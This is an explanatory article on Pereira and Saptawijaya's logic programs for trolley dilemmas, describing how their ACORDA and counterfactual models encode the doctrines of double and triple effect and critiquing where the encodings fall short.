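# Pereira and Saptawijaya's logic programs for trolley cases under the doctrines of double and triple effect

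## What are the trolley cases, and what do double and triple effect say about them?

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that deals with programs able to make or assess moral decisions. In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2007), the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira of the Universidade Nova de Lisboa and Ari Saptawijaya of the Universitas Indonesia set out to write a moral doctrine as explicit rules, describe a dilemma as a set of facts, and have a computer work out which action the doctrine allows. Their dilemmas came from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which an agent can save five people from a runaway trolley, but one other person will die as a result. They used the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of achieving a greater good, but not as an intended means to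 it. They chose it because people's answers to trolley questions seemed to fit it. Their longer-term aim was a toolkit for encoding whatever moral rules a user chose, so the project does not depend on double effect being correct.

The work went through several versions, and the first three share a title. The 2007 paper covers only double effect, and the blog Moral Machines (2009) lists it among the proceedings of a Portuguese artificial intelligence conference held in Guimarães in December 2007. The journal article, *Modelling morality with prospective logic* (2009), adds triple effect, a revision of the doctrine by the philosopher Frances Kamm, and the book chapter, *Modeling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2011), also covers it. Pereira and Saptawijaya later rebuilt the models around counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened had something been different. The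 Association for Logic Programming published a summary, *Conterfactual in Critical Morality* (2015). A book followed in 2016 and a further paper on counterfactuals in 2017.

### The six cases

In all six trolley cases, the conductor has fainted and the trolley is heading for five people on a track whose banks are too steep for them to get clear in time. The agent can do nothing and let the five die, or act, which saves them and kills one man. Pereira and Saptawijaya took the cases from the legal scholar John Mikhail, who used them in research on moral judgment.

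| Case | What the agent can do | What saves the five | Where the one man is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a parallel side track | The side track, which leads the trolley away | On the side track |
| Footbridge | Shove a heavy man onto the track | The man's body, which stops the trolley | Next to the agent, on a bridge over the track |
| Loop Track | Throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main one | The man's body, which slows the trolley and gives the five time to escape | On the loop |
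| Man-in-front | Throw a switch that turns the trolley temporarily onto a side track | A heavy object on the side track, which slows the trolley and gives the five time to escape | On the side track, in front of the object |
| Drop Man | Throw a switch that drops a heavy man into the trolley's path | The man's body, which stops the trolley | On a footbridge over the track |
| Collapse Bridge | Throw a switch that collapses a footbridge into the trolley's path | The bridge, which stops the trolley | On the footbridge |

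### Double effect

Pereira and Saptawijaya take their wording of double effect from the psychologist Marc Hauser's book *Moral Minds*. Under this doctrine, harming someone is permissible if the harm is a foreseen consequence of an act that will lead to a greater good, but impermissible if it is "an intended means to a greater good". Each case weighs five lives against one, so the verdict depends entirely on whether harming the man is an intended means of saving the five or a foreseen consequence of saving them.

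Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, suggested a way to find out what part the man plays in saving the five, which is to ask whether the agent could still have saved them if the man had gone out of existence just before the agent acted. In Bystander, the agent could, because the trolley would roll down an empty side track. In Man-in-front, the heavy object would still slow the trolley, and in Collapse Bridge, the bridge would still block it. The man's death in these three cases is a side effect, and double effect permits the act. In Footbridge, Drop Man and Loop Track, the agent would have nothing to put in the trolley's way without the man, and the five would die. The man is the means of saving them in these cases, and double effect forbids the act.

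Two of the pairings are close to controlled comparisons. Drop Man and Collapse Bridge have the same switch, footbridge and number of deaths, and differ only in whether the man or the bridge under him stops the trolley. Loop Track and Man-in-front differ in much the same way. Drop Man also counts against the rival view that the act in Footbridge is wrong because the agent lays hands on someone, since the agent in Drop Man only touches a switch.

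Hauser's sentence abridges the doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional formulations with four conditions each. Joseph Mangan's, from 1949, requires that the act be in itself good or at least indifferent, that the agent intend the good effect and not the evil one, that the good not come about by means of the evil, and that there be a proportionately grave reason for permitting the evil. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that an agent who could attain the good effect without the bad one should do so. Most of this makes no difference to the six cases, since the agent never has a milder alternative and the numbers never change. It would matter if the agent had a third option or the stakes were smaller. Philosophers also disagree about how much the doctrine permits. Elizabeth Anscombe, who held an absolutist version, denied that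 it permits anyone to swerve the trolley, so the favourable verdict on Bystander depends on how the doctrine is read.

A more awkward difficulty is what counts as the means. The agent on the footbridge needs the man's body in front of the trolley but does not strictly need him to be hurt. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, considers the natural idea that people intend only the expected consequences that explain why they act. On that account, the harm in Footbridge is no more intended than the harm in Bystander, because the agent would be happy for the man to survive unhurt. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something in order to further a purpose through that involvement, and Fitzpatrick thinks this version best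 fits the evidence on ordinary moral judgment. Pereira and Saptawijaya do not discuss the problem, but they count the killing as intentional whenever a human body stops or slows the trolley, which in practice puts them closer to Quinn than to Hauser's wording.

### Thomson's loop

Thomson proposed her vanishing test only to argue that it was too simple, and the loop case was one of her reasons. In this case, the two tracks from Bystander curve round and join. The five are thin, but together their bodies would stop a trolley that came straight at them. The one man on the other branch is fat enough to stop it alone. If the agent turns the trolley, it hits him and never reaches the five. If he were not there, it would run round the loop and kill them from the other side. The agent therefore needs him to save the five, just as a surgeon who wants to cut up a healthy patient for organs to save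 five others needs that patient. Thomson admitted that some people feel more discomfort about turning the trolley here than in Bystander, but she could not believe that an extra bit of track makes "a major moral difference", and concluded that the agent may turn it.

If that is right, double effect gives the wrong answer, since it forbids diverting the trolley onto a man whose body is needed to stop it. Michael Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, reports that most moral philosophers who have stated a view find diverting the trolley permissible, though survey respondents are more divided.

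Thomson's argument has two premises: that one may turn the trolley in Bystander, and that the added track changes nothing important. Michael Costa challenged the second. In Thomson's layout, the trolley would have come round and killed the one man from behind if the five had not been in the way, so the five shield him as much as he shields them. Costa thought this was part of the reason why diverting is permissible. Otsuka removes the complication by stipulating that without the five the trolley would continue harmlessly down the main line. Thomson herself rejected the first premise in 2008, arguing that a bystander may not turn the trolley even in Bystander. On her later view, the loop no longer counts against double effect, but Bystander does, at least against Hauser's version.

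### Kamm's triple effect

Kamm accepts that diverting the trolley is permissible in the loop case but that pushing someone off a bridge to stop it is not, and she revises the doctrine of double effect to fit both judgments. She makes her argument in *Intricate Ethics* (2007), and Liao (2008) divides it into four steps in *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect*.

Kamm first distinguishes two threats to the five people. The first is the trolley coming at them from the front. Diverting it removes that threat but creates a second, because the trolley will now travel round the loop and come at them from the other direction. Hitting the man removes only the second threat.

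Kamm then distinguishes acting *because* something will happen from acting *in order that* it happen. In her example, the hosts of a party want to have fun, but would not hold it if they had to clean up alone. They foresee that their guests will feel indebted and help. So they hold the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Similarly, Kamm argues, the agent in the loop case diverts the trolley because the man will be hit, and would not divert it otherwise, but does not divert it in order to hit him. So the fact that an agent would not have acted without an effect does not show that the agent intended it.

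Kamm needs another test for intention, so she borrows three marks of it from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People who intend a result look for means to it, try another way if the first fails, and filter out plans that conflict with it. She argues that the agent in the loop case need not do any of these things. The agent notices that a step already needed to turn the trolley away from the five will also hit the man, without having looked for a way to hit him. If the trolley were going to jump over him, the agent would not be committed to giving it an extra push to make it hit him. The agent could also consistently divert the trolley and then try to get the man out of the way.

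The last step is to explain why the distinction should matter morally. The agent's primary reason for acting is to keep the trolley from hitting the five from the front. The new threat would defeat that reason, but hitting the man removes that threat. In Kamm's view, this gives the agent a secondary reason to go ahead, but it does not make hitting the man a goal.

The *Intricate Ethics* review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the doctrine of triple effect. It says that a greater good that we cause, and whose expected existence is a condition of our acting, may justify a lesser evil. We must not intend the evil, though it may be a condition of our acting, and we need not intend the good. Pereira and Saptawijaya leave out this last point in their simpler version, which describes triple effect as double effect plus a tolerance for acts done because an evil will occur. Both doctrines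 still forbid shoving the man in Footbridge, because the shove helps the five only by getting him hit and removes no earlier threat.

Pereira and Saptawijaya add a variant of the loop case to show the limit of what triple effect permits. The loop is empty, so a diverted trolley will come round and kill the five unless the agent also shoves a man onto the loop. In the original case, the man is already there and the diversion alone leads to his death. The variant requires a further act whose only purpose is to put him where the trolley will hit him. Triple effect therefore permits throwing the switch when the man is already on the loop, but forbids throwing it and then shoving him there. The shove corresponds to the extra push that Kamm's agent need not be willing to give.

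### Objections to Kamm's answer

Otsuka agrees that the hosts do not hold the party in order to get the cleaning done, since nobody does a thing in order to mitigate the bad consequences of doing that very thing. But he thinks the loop is different. The fun of the party is worth something whether or not anyone cleans up, while diverting the trolley does not eliminate or lessen the threat to the five unless the trolley hits the man and stops. Otsuka therefore concludes that the agent intends the trolley to hit the man.

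Otsuka also doubts that anyone can distinguish the loop case from the bridge case. In an example he takes from Derek Parfit, the loop is empty at first, but the diverted trolley presses a lever that makes someone fall from a bridge into its path. Parfit reported that Kamm still thought it permissible to divert the trolley, which makes the permitted cases hard to separate from Drop Man. In another example, from John Martin Fischer, the agent shunts the train upward instead of sideways, and Otsuka agrees with Fischer that the direction cannot matter morally.

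Liao makes a similar point about the agent's purpose. A trolley that hits the five from behind is as lethal as one that hits them from the front, and might arrive sooner, so on any plausible description the agent's end is that the trolley not hit them at all. He also thinks the borrowed criteria for intention are too demanding. Suppose a party guest notices that the nuts an enemy has just asked for would kill the enemy, and passes them over. The guest hasn't considered different ways to kill the enemy and may not plan to try again if the enemy leaves the nuts alone, but the guest plainly intends the enemy's death. Even if the distinction did apply to the loop, Liao doubts that it would excuse much, because the agent still takes advantage of the man's presence on the track.

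In *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, Kamm (2008) asks whether an intervention has a point apart from hitting the man. She finds none in a case of Alastair Norcross's, where speeding up a trolley helps the five only by making it hit someone. But suppose only a faster trolley would jump over the five, and it would then hit a man whose body kept it from looping back. Speeding it up would then have a point of its own, even though the five would still die if the man were absent. Kamm adds that Otsuka conceded in correspondence that her argument from rescue, which concerns trying to get the man out of the way, can still be used against his view.

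The disagreement therefore rests on whether turning the trolley off its first course achieves anything when it will come back by another route. Liao's view seems to describe any likely agent better, since it is hard to imagine someone at the switch who cares which side the trolley comes from. Kamm describes an agent whose only aim is to turn the trolley from its original course and who merely foresees that the five will live, but she calls that reading of the agent's intentions unrealistic. Otsuka notes that Kamm, who supports triple effect, also raises a number of problems for it, but none that bear on the loop. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite Otsuka when they introduce triple effect as the explanation of why one may divert the trolley, but they do not mention that he rejects that explanation.

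## How does the program reach a verdict under double effect?

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a separate logic program for each trolley case. A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. They ran the programs in ACORDA, a system for prospective logic programming, in which a program derives the consequences of each of several hypotheses before selecting one.

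Lopes and Pereira introduced ACORDA in 2006, in *Prospective Logic Programming with ACORDA*, and tried it on dental diagnosis. In their example, a patient feels pain when the dentist taps a tooth. The program contains three possible causes, a lesion at the tip of the root and two kinds of fracture, but no information that favours one of them. It therefore prompts the user for X-ray results. When the user answers that the X-ray shows a dark area and no trace of a fracture, the program rules out both fractures and selects the lesion.

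The trolley programs choose among actions rather than diagnoses. They contain all the facts from the start, so ACORDA does not need to request more information. It lists the available actions, derives the consequences of each, discards the scenarios that break a rule, and selects the best one that remains.

### Bystander, step by step

The Bystander program opens with three facts: there is a side track (`side_track`), John is on it (`on_side(john)`), and John is human (`human(john)`). It then lists the agent's two options. The line `expect(watching)` makes doing nothing available, and `expect(throwing_switch) <- side_track` makes throwing the switch available if there is a side track (the arrow means "if"). These two actions are the program's abducibles, the hypotheses it may assume. Two more lines stop it from assuming both at once.

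Further rules trace what each action leads to. Capital letters stand for any object or number that fits.

| Action | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | `train_straight <- consider(watching)` | If the agent watches, the trolley goes straight on |
| Watching | `end(die(5)) <- train_straight` | If the trolley goes straight on, the outcome is five deaths |
| Throwing the switch | `turn_side <- consider(throwing_switch)` | If the agent throws the switch, the trolley turns |
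| Throwing the switch | `kill(1) <- human(X), on_side(X), turn_side` | If the trolley turns and a human is on the side track, the agent kills one person |
| Throwing the switch | `end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- turn_side, kill(N)` | If the trolley turns and the agent kills N people, the outcome is that the five live and the killing does not count as intentional |

An abductive stable model is a consistent scenario made up of the assumed actions and everything that follows from them. The Bystander case has two such models. In one, the agent watches and the outcome is `end(die(5))`. In the other, the agent throws the switch and the outcome is `end(save_men,ni_kill(1))`.

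Next come the integrity constraints, which are rules that discard every scenario in which a stated condition holds. There are two:

- `falsum <- not observed_end` discards any scenario that has no final outcome. The word `falsum` stands for a contradiction, and `not` holds whenever the program cannot derive what comes after it. This constraint makes ACORDA follow every action through to an ending, so that there is something to compare.
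- `falsum <- intentional_killing` discards any scenario that contains an intentional killing. For double effect, the definition is `intentional_killing <- end(save_men,i_kill(Y))`, so the constraint applies whenever the outcome carries the label `i_kill`.

Both Bystander scenarios have an outcome, and neither carries that label, so both survive.

The last step is an a posteriori preference, which chooses among the remaining scenarios by comparing their consequences. The first version was a short routine in the programming language Prolog. *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA* (2007) restates it as two rules. The first, `elim([end(die(N))]) <- exists([end(save_men,ni_kill(K))]), N > K`, eliminates watching if it would let more people die than throwing the switch would kill. The second, `elim([end(save_men,ni_kill(K))]) <- exists([end(die(N))]), N =< K`, eliminates throwing the switch if it would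 kill at least as many people as watching would let die.

The short paper also replaces John with a number, `human_on_side_track(N)`, and keeps five people on the main track. With one person on the side track, the first rule eliminates watching and the program chooses the switch. With five, the second rule eliminates the switch and the program chooses to watch, as it does with six. Pereira and Saptawijaya report no runs with five or six people, but the rules allow no other result. The program therefore chooses inaction in a tie, which fits Hauser's wording, since exchanging five lives for five is not a greater good.

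The program's choice does not always show exactly what double effect permits. The scenarios that satisfy the constraints can include impermissible actions, although Pereira and Saptawijaya describe them as the ones with only permissible actions. With six people on the side track, throwing the switch would satisfy the constraints because the outcome would still carry the label `ni_kill`, but double effect does not permit killing six to save five. The final list can omit permissible actions. In the ordinary Bystander case, it contains only throwing the switch, although the doctrine permits the agent to throw it without requiring it. Determining what the doctrine permits therefore requires looking at both lists.

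In *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira (2015) later linked the two steps to the dual-process model in psychology, in which moral judgment combines quick, intuitive reactions with slower reasoning. They compared the constraint against intentional killing to the quick reaction, and the preference for fewer deaths to the slower reasoning. The code supports this comparison only loosely, because the constraint applies to the outcome of a scenario, so ACORDA must derive an action's consequences before it can reject the action.

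### Footbridge and the rock

In Footbridge, two rules derive the label from what stops the trolley, so the programmer does not attach it to the action directly. Any object the agent shoves lands on the track, and a heavy one stops the trolley. The shove kills one person if the object is human and nobody if it is inanimate. The first rule, `end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)`, makes the killing intentional if a human stops the trolley. The second has `inanimate_object(X)` in place of `human(X)` and gives `ni_kill(N)`. Shoving the man therefore leads to `end(save_men,i_kill(1))`, and the constraint discards it.

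Pereira and Saptawijaya tried these rules on two variants with a heavy rock. In variant (a), the man and the rock are both next to the agent, who can watch, shove the man or shove the rock. The constraint rules out shoving the man. The preference then rules out watching, because five people die if the agent watches and none die if the agent shoves the rock.

In variant (b), either the man or the rock is next to the agent, but not both. The program has two rules for this, each placing one of them there if the other is absent, so ACORDA produces scenarios for both situations. Three scenarios satisfy the constraints: watching next to the man, watching next to the rock, and shoving the rock. The agent should watch if the man is there and shove the rock if the rock is there.

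The usual preference cannot give this answer, because it compares every scenario with every other. It would eliminate the scenario in which the agent stands next to the man and watches, because fewer people die if the agent shoves the rock, even though an agent next to the man has no rock to shove. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore wrote a different preference for this variant, which in the later notation is `elim([end(die(N)),stand_near(rock)])`. It eliminates any scenario in which people die while the rock is within reach. This gives the right answer, but it doesn't compare numbers of deaths and works only for cases with a rock next to the agent.

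### The other four cases

The 2007 conference paper had room only for the Bystander and Footbridge code, and Pereira and Saptawijaya printed the rest in the 2009 journal version. The other four programs reuse Footbridge's two labelling rules, but the two side-track cases replace `stop_train` with `slowdown_train`.

In Loop Track and Drop Man, the heavy thing that slows or stops the trolley is human, so the program labels the killing `i_kill` and the constraint discards the scenario. In Man-in-front the heavy thing is a rock, and in Collapse Bridge it is the bridge, so the program labels the killing `ni_kill`.

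Loop Track also comes in variants with a rock. Variant (a) has two loops, with the man on the left one and the rock on the right. Variant (b) has one loop with either the man or the rock on it, and a third variant deals with triple effect. The printed code for (b) mistakenly describes the outcome as `save(5)`, while the constraint checks for `save_men`. As printed, the program would not classify the killing of the man as intentional. The constraint did discard that scenario in the results, so Pereira and Saptawijaya presumably ran a corrected version. They must also have adapted the replacement preference, since the usual one would give the wrong result here, as it does in Footbridge (b).

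These are the results they report for double effect:

| Case | Scenarios that survive the constraints | Final scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Watch; throw the switch | Throw the switch |
| Footbridge (a), man and rock | Watch; shove the rock | Shove the rock |
| Footbridge (b), man or rock | Watch next to the man; watch next to the rock; shove the rock | Watch next to the man; shove the rock |
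| Loop Track (a), two loops | Watch; turn the trolley towards the rock | Turn the trolley towards the rock |
| Loop Track (b), man or rock | Watch with the man on the loop; watch with the rock on the loop; turn the trolley towards the rock | Watch with the man on the loop; turn the trolley towards the rock |
| Man-in-front | Watch; throw the switch | Throw the switch |
| Drop Man | Watch | Watch |
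| Collapse Bridge | Watch; throw the switch | Throw the switch |

The scenarios in (b) with the man stand in for the original Footbridge and Loop Track cases, which have no rows of their own.

### Where the moral distinction comes from

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, object that the labels `i_kill` and `ni_kill` put the moral answer into the description of the case. In their view, the programmer tells the program whether an outcome satisfies the doctrine, so the program does not reason about what makes a killing intentional. They also object that every new case needs a new program, and that the rules link actions to consequences without any account of causation. They conclude that the approach is not the general framework Pereira and Saptawijaya wanted. Deckert, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues (2019) made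 a similar complaint about generality in a talk on Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2016 book. ACORDA still handles the trolley cases in that book, according to Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modeling morality using logic programming* (2016).

The objection is right about Bystander. The programmer wrote `ni_kill` into the rule for turning the trolley, and nothing else in the program explains why that killing is unintentional. If the programmer had written `i_kill` instead, the program would have forbidden turning the trolley.

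In the five cases other than Bystander, the programmer states who is human, what is heavy and where everything is, and the program determines whether a killing is intentional from whether a human stops or slows the trolley. This test of intention is crude, but it is the same in all five. Bystander does not fit it because nothing on the side track needs to stop the trolley. A single rule that classified a killing as unintentional unless a human body stops or slows the trolley would have covered all six cases.

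Small changes to the printed programs show how crude the test is. The Man-in-front program records that Jack is in front of the rock, but not that he is heavy or on the side track. If the programmer added those two facts, the program would derive that Jack slows the trolley, label the killing intentional and forbid throwing the switch. But the rock would have slowed the trolley without him, so his death would still be a side effect by Thomson's vanishing test.

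Removing the man causes a worse problem. In Bystander, the program can derive that the five live only if it first derives `kill(N)`, which requires someone on the side track. With nobody there, throwing the switch has no outcome, so the first constraint discards it and the agent lets the five die even though the side track is empty. The printed programs for Man-in-front and Collapse Bridge go wrong in the same way. The fault is easy to repair, since Footbridge already has a rule under which shoving a rock kills nobody, and the generalised Bystander program works if the programmer enters zero. But the fault supports what Berreby and colleagues say about causation. Double effect permits the act in these three cases because the five do not need the man to die, whereas the printed rules make their rescue depend on his death. The later counterfactual test checks for that dependence directly.

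Berreby and colleagues offer an alternative that starts from a description of the world without moral labels. Their program divides the tracks into numbered sections and places the trolley and three groups of people: five on the main track, one on the side track and one on a bridge. The agent can push the man off the bridge or throw the switch, and the trolley then runs from section to section until it hits someone. The program uses general rules to work out which events cause or prevent others. An event is undesirable if it violates a right, such as by ending a life, and an action is impermissible if it causes one undesirable event that prevents another. Pushing the man is impermissible because it causes a crash that kills him, and that crash prevents the one that would kill the five. Throwing the switch also causes a crash, but it is permissible because the five are already safe by then.

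This approach produces both verdicts with one program and uses the order of events to distinguish means from side effects. The programmer still has to decide which events are undesirable, and the program counts anything used as a means as intended. Berreby and colleagues tested it only on versions of Bystander and Footbridge, so they have not shown that it distinguishes closer pairs of cases, such as Drop Man and Collapse Bridge.

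Pereira and Saptawijaya wanted their toolkit to encode moral rules "as declaratively as possible", so that users state the rules and leave the computation to the system. They partly succeeded. The two constraints and the preference for fewer deaths are fairly easy to read and carry over from case to case, apart from the (b) variants. But the constraint against intentional killing depends on labels that each case program has to supply, and Saptawijaya and Pereira acknowledge that the definition of intentional killing depends on the rules in each case and on the doctrine. Encoding a very different moral rule would probably require rewriting the cases as well. In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira describe the more modest aim of showing that logic programming can express different moral viewpoints, which the ACORDA programs achieve.

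### Uncertain outcomes

*Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2012) added probabilities. In its version of Bystander, the five may help one another off the track. Each has a 3/5 chance of getting help. Someone who gets help still dies with probability 0.4, and someone who doesn't is certain to die. The chance that all five die is then 0.107. The program multiplies this chance by five and compares the result with the one death on the side track, so it throws the switch only if the chance is above 1/5. With these numbers, it watches. If the risk to someone who gets help rises to 0.6, the chance that all five die becomes 0.254 and the program throws the switch. This calculation ignores outcomes in which only some of the five die. With the original numbers, each has a 0.64 chance of dying, so an average of 3.2 people would die if the agent watched. A program that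 counted all expected deaths would therefore throw the switch in both versions. The paper also revised Footbridge so that the man might survive the fall and turn the trolley himself. That program picks the action with the better expected result, including the risk that the man later takes revenge on the agent, and has no constraint against intentional killing.

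## How do the programs tell triple effect from double effect?

The double-effect programs forbid every act in which a human body stops or slows the trolley, so they cannot permit the loop case that Kamm wanted to allow. For triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a third variant of Loop Track, (c), which combines the ordinary loop, where triple effect permits throwing the switch, with the empty loop, where it forbids shoving a man onto the track.

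### Loop Track (c)

As in the (b) variants, a pair of rules makes ACORDA consider both situations. The agent can watch or throw the switch. If the loop is empty and the agent throws the switch, the agent can then also choose `shoving`, which puts a heavy man on the loop.

The outcomes no longer carry the labels `i_kill` and `ni_kill`. If the trolley hits a man who was already there, the outcome is `standing_hitting`, and if it hits a man the agent shoved there, the outcome is `placing_hitting`. The constraint against intentional killing stays, but the definition of intentional killing becomes `intentional_killing <- end(save_men,placing_hitting)`.

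| Loop | Action | Outcome | Survives the constraints | In the final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man on it | Watch | Five die | Yes | No |
| Man on it | Throw the switch | `standing_hitting` | Yes | Yes |
| Empty | Watch | Five die | Yes | Yes |
| Empty | Throw the switch | Five die | Yes | No |
| Empty | Throw the switch and shove the man | `placing_hitting` | No | No |

The results Pereira and Saptawijaya report fit triple effect. But the final list must depend on a preference they do not print, because the usual one requires the label `ni_kill` and so would eliminate nothing here. The list also excludes throwing the switch onto an empty loop but includes watching, although five people die either way.

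Pereira and Saptawijaya explain the difference between the two killings with a feature of ACORDA called inspection, which checks whether something is true in a scenario without assuming any further action. When the man is already on the loop, inspection shows that he is there once the program has assumed only that the agent throws the switch. When the loop is empty, the program would also have to assume the shove to put a man there. This is a reasonable way to express the idea that the agent in the first case merely takes advantage of the man's presence. But the verdict comes from the constraint, which has already discarded the shove because of the name of its outcome.

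### Two doctrines, two descriptions

Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs apply only one doctrine to each case: double effect to variants (a) and (b), and triple effect to (c). Each constraint works only with the labels written for it. If someone ran (c) with the double-effect constraint, it would forbid nothing, not even shoving the man onto the loop, because it checks for `i_kill`, which does not appear in (c).

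The reverse swap also gives a wrong result. Both doctrines forbid shoving the man in Footbridge, but the triple-effect constraint would allow it because the Footbridge program has no outcome named `placing_hitting`. The usual preference would not remove the shove either, because it never compares outcomes labelled `i_kill`. In the variant where both a man and a rock are within reach, the final list would include shoving the man as well as shoving the rock.

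A shared description would have avoided both problems. It could record whether a human body stops the trolley and, separately, whether the agent put that person in its path. Double effect would forbid the act if a body stops the trolley, while triple effect would forbid it only if the agent also put the person there. These rules would give the intended verdicts in all six cases and in the loop with a shove.

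The 2009 article by Pereira and Saptawijaya has the same code and constraint as the 2011 chapter. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, a condensed report of their 2016 book, Saptawijaya and Pereira keep this approach and refer readers to the earlier work for the details. They also add a second method, which uses counterfactuals, needs no definition of intentional killing, and runs in a different system, QUALM.

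### The counterfactual test

Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming* (2017) gives the fullest account of this method for the loop case. They take an action, the goal it serves and a harm it causes, and check whether the statement "if the harm had not happened, the goal would not have been reached" is valid. If it is, the harm is a cause of reaching the goal, and double effect forbids the action; otherwise, the harm is a side effect.

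Pereira and Saptawijaya use three steps from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to decide whether such a statement is valid. They explain what actually happened, intervene by changing one event, and then predict what would have followed. Their version leaves out the probabilities that Pearl's calculates and returns only "valid" or "not valid".

The loop program has three rules and one fact:

- `sav <- hit`: the five are safe if the trolley hits the man.
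- `hit <- tst, mst`: the trolley hits the man if the trolley and the man are both on the side track.
- `tst <- div`: the trolley is on the side track if the agent diverts it.
- `mst`: the man is on the side track.

The only hypothesis the program may assume is `div`. For double effect, the statement to check is "if the trolley had not hit the man, the five would have died".

1. **Explain.** The program looks for assumptions that account for the facts, which are that the trolley hit the man and the five survived. The only explanation is that the agent diverted the trolley, so the program adds `div`.
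2. **Intervene.** The rule for `hit` gains an extra condition, `not make_not(hit)`, which works as an off switch. Adding `make_not(hit)` then blocks the collision and leaves everything else as it was. The trolley is still on the side track, and so is the man.
3. **Predict.** Without `hit`, the program can no longer derive `sav`. The statement is valid, so double effect forbids diverting the trolley.

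For triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya add the statement "if nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him". This statement is not valid in the loop case, because the man was already on the track. They conclude that no deliberate act was needed to put him in the trolley's way, and that triple effect permits diverting the trolley.

In the version with a push, the loop starts empty. The rule `mst <- psh` replaces the fact `mst`, and the program may now assume pushing as well as diverting. The explanation of what happened includes both actions. As before, the five die if the collision is blocked. Blocking the push now prevents the collision, so both statements are valid and both doctrines forbid the combined act.

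| | Loop with the man on it | Empty loop and a push |
|---|---|---|
| If the trolley had not hit the man, the five would have died | Valid | Valid |
| If nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him | Not valid | Valid |
| Double effect | Forbids | Forbids |
| Triple effect | Permits | Forbids |

Pereira and Saptawijaya also apply the first statement to two bombings that each end a war and kill the same number of civilians. The statement is valid for terror bombing, where the deaths frighten the enemy into surrender, but not for tactical bombing, where destroying a military target ends the war and the deaths are a side effect.

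The method removes the main faults of the ACORDA version. Both doctrines now use the same description of the loop, and nobody has to label a killing as intentional. The method would also handle Footbridge correctly, since saving the five depends on the collision, which can't happen without the shove.

One program can cover both Bystander and the loop. In an example from Saptawijaya and Pereira, fog hides the far end of the side track, so the agent believes the track is straight. The program then derives that the five are safe as soon as the trolley leaves the main line. The statement about the collision is not valid, and double effect permits the diversion. When the fog lifts, the program is updated with the fact that the track loops, and the same statement becomes valid. The agent can then defend its earlier decision as permissible given what it knew.

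The triple-effect verdict on the ordinary loop has weaker support than it seems to, because the procedure stops at its first step. That step has to explain a push that did not happen, and `psh` is neither a fact nor a permitted assumption. The program therefore never tests whether the trolley would still hit the man without a push. A statement about any other event missing from the program would fail in the same way. If a programmer described the version with a push but wrote the man's presence as a plain fact, triple effect would permit that version too.

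### When something else would have saved the five

Suppose there is also a rock further round the loop, heavy enough to stop the trolley if the man does not. This adds one rule to the program, under which the five are safe if the trolley is on the side track and the rock is there. The agent diverts the trolley, and the man's body stops it, as before. But when the program blocks the collision, the rock saves the five, so the statement "if the trolley had not hit the man, the five would have died" is no longer valid. The test now counts his death as a side effect, and double effect permits the diversion.

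One could accept that verdict, since an agent who knows about the rock does not need the man. Thomson's vanishing test gives the same answer. The verdict is much harder to accept in Footbridge. Suppose an automatic brake beyond the bridge would have stopped the trolley, and the agent shoves the man anyway. The five would have lived without the shove, so the killing counts as a side effect and the test does not rule it out, even though the brake made the killing pointless. A preference for fewer deaths would still favour watching, but the part of the model meant to identify killings used as a means would have misclassified this one.

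Pereira and Saptawijaya knew that counterfactuals work this way. In their opening example, lightning strikes a dry forest and a fire breaks out. The statement "without the lightning there would have been no fire" is valid if a storm was the only cause, but not if there was also a barbecue. They do not apply this point to the trolley cases.

Pereira and Saptawijaya handle one moral case with two sufficient causes. Two allied countries carry out a terror bombing together, and the deaths caused by either would be enough to frighten the enemy. Pereira and Saptawijaya remove both sets of deaths at once, which makes the statement valid. This method works because both causes are harms from what they treat as a joint action. It does not extend to harmless backups. If the programmer could remove the rock along with the man, Man-in-front would become a case of using the man as a means, because the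 five would die with both removed.

A backup also causes a problem in Saptawijaya and Pereira's sequel to the foggy loop. The man on the track turns out to be too light to stop the trolley, so the agent pushes a heavy cart off a bridge onto the loop. The agent then learns that a fat man was inside the cart. Saptawijaya and Pereira report that the five would have died if the trolley had not hit the man in the cart. By their printed rules, however, the cart is heavy enough by itself, so the five would have lived. His death should therefore be a side effect, in which case double effect would not forbid the push and triple effect would not be needed to permit it.

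Berreby and colleagues avoid defining causation by counterfactuals because of backup causes. In their example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw another if she does not. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, but she still caused it to shatter. Their program therefore follows the chain of events that actually occurred, and it counts something as a consequence of an event even if another event would otherwise have produced it.

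This solves the problem for causing but not entirely for preventing, and saving the five means preventing a crash. Berreby and colleagues say that one event prevents another only if the other would otherwise have happened. By that definition, a man whose body stops a trolley just before an automatic brake would have stopped it prevents nothing, so the pointless shove is again not forbidden. Their printed rules are looser and check only whether the crash's other preconditions hold, so the program might still forbid the shove.

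### Where the agent's intention comes in

The counterfactual test depends on how the man came to be on the track, rather than on Kamm's distinction between "because" and "in order that". The two criteria often give the same result, since someone who pushes a man into the trolley's path has usually set out to make it hit him, but they can also give different results.

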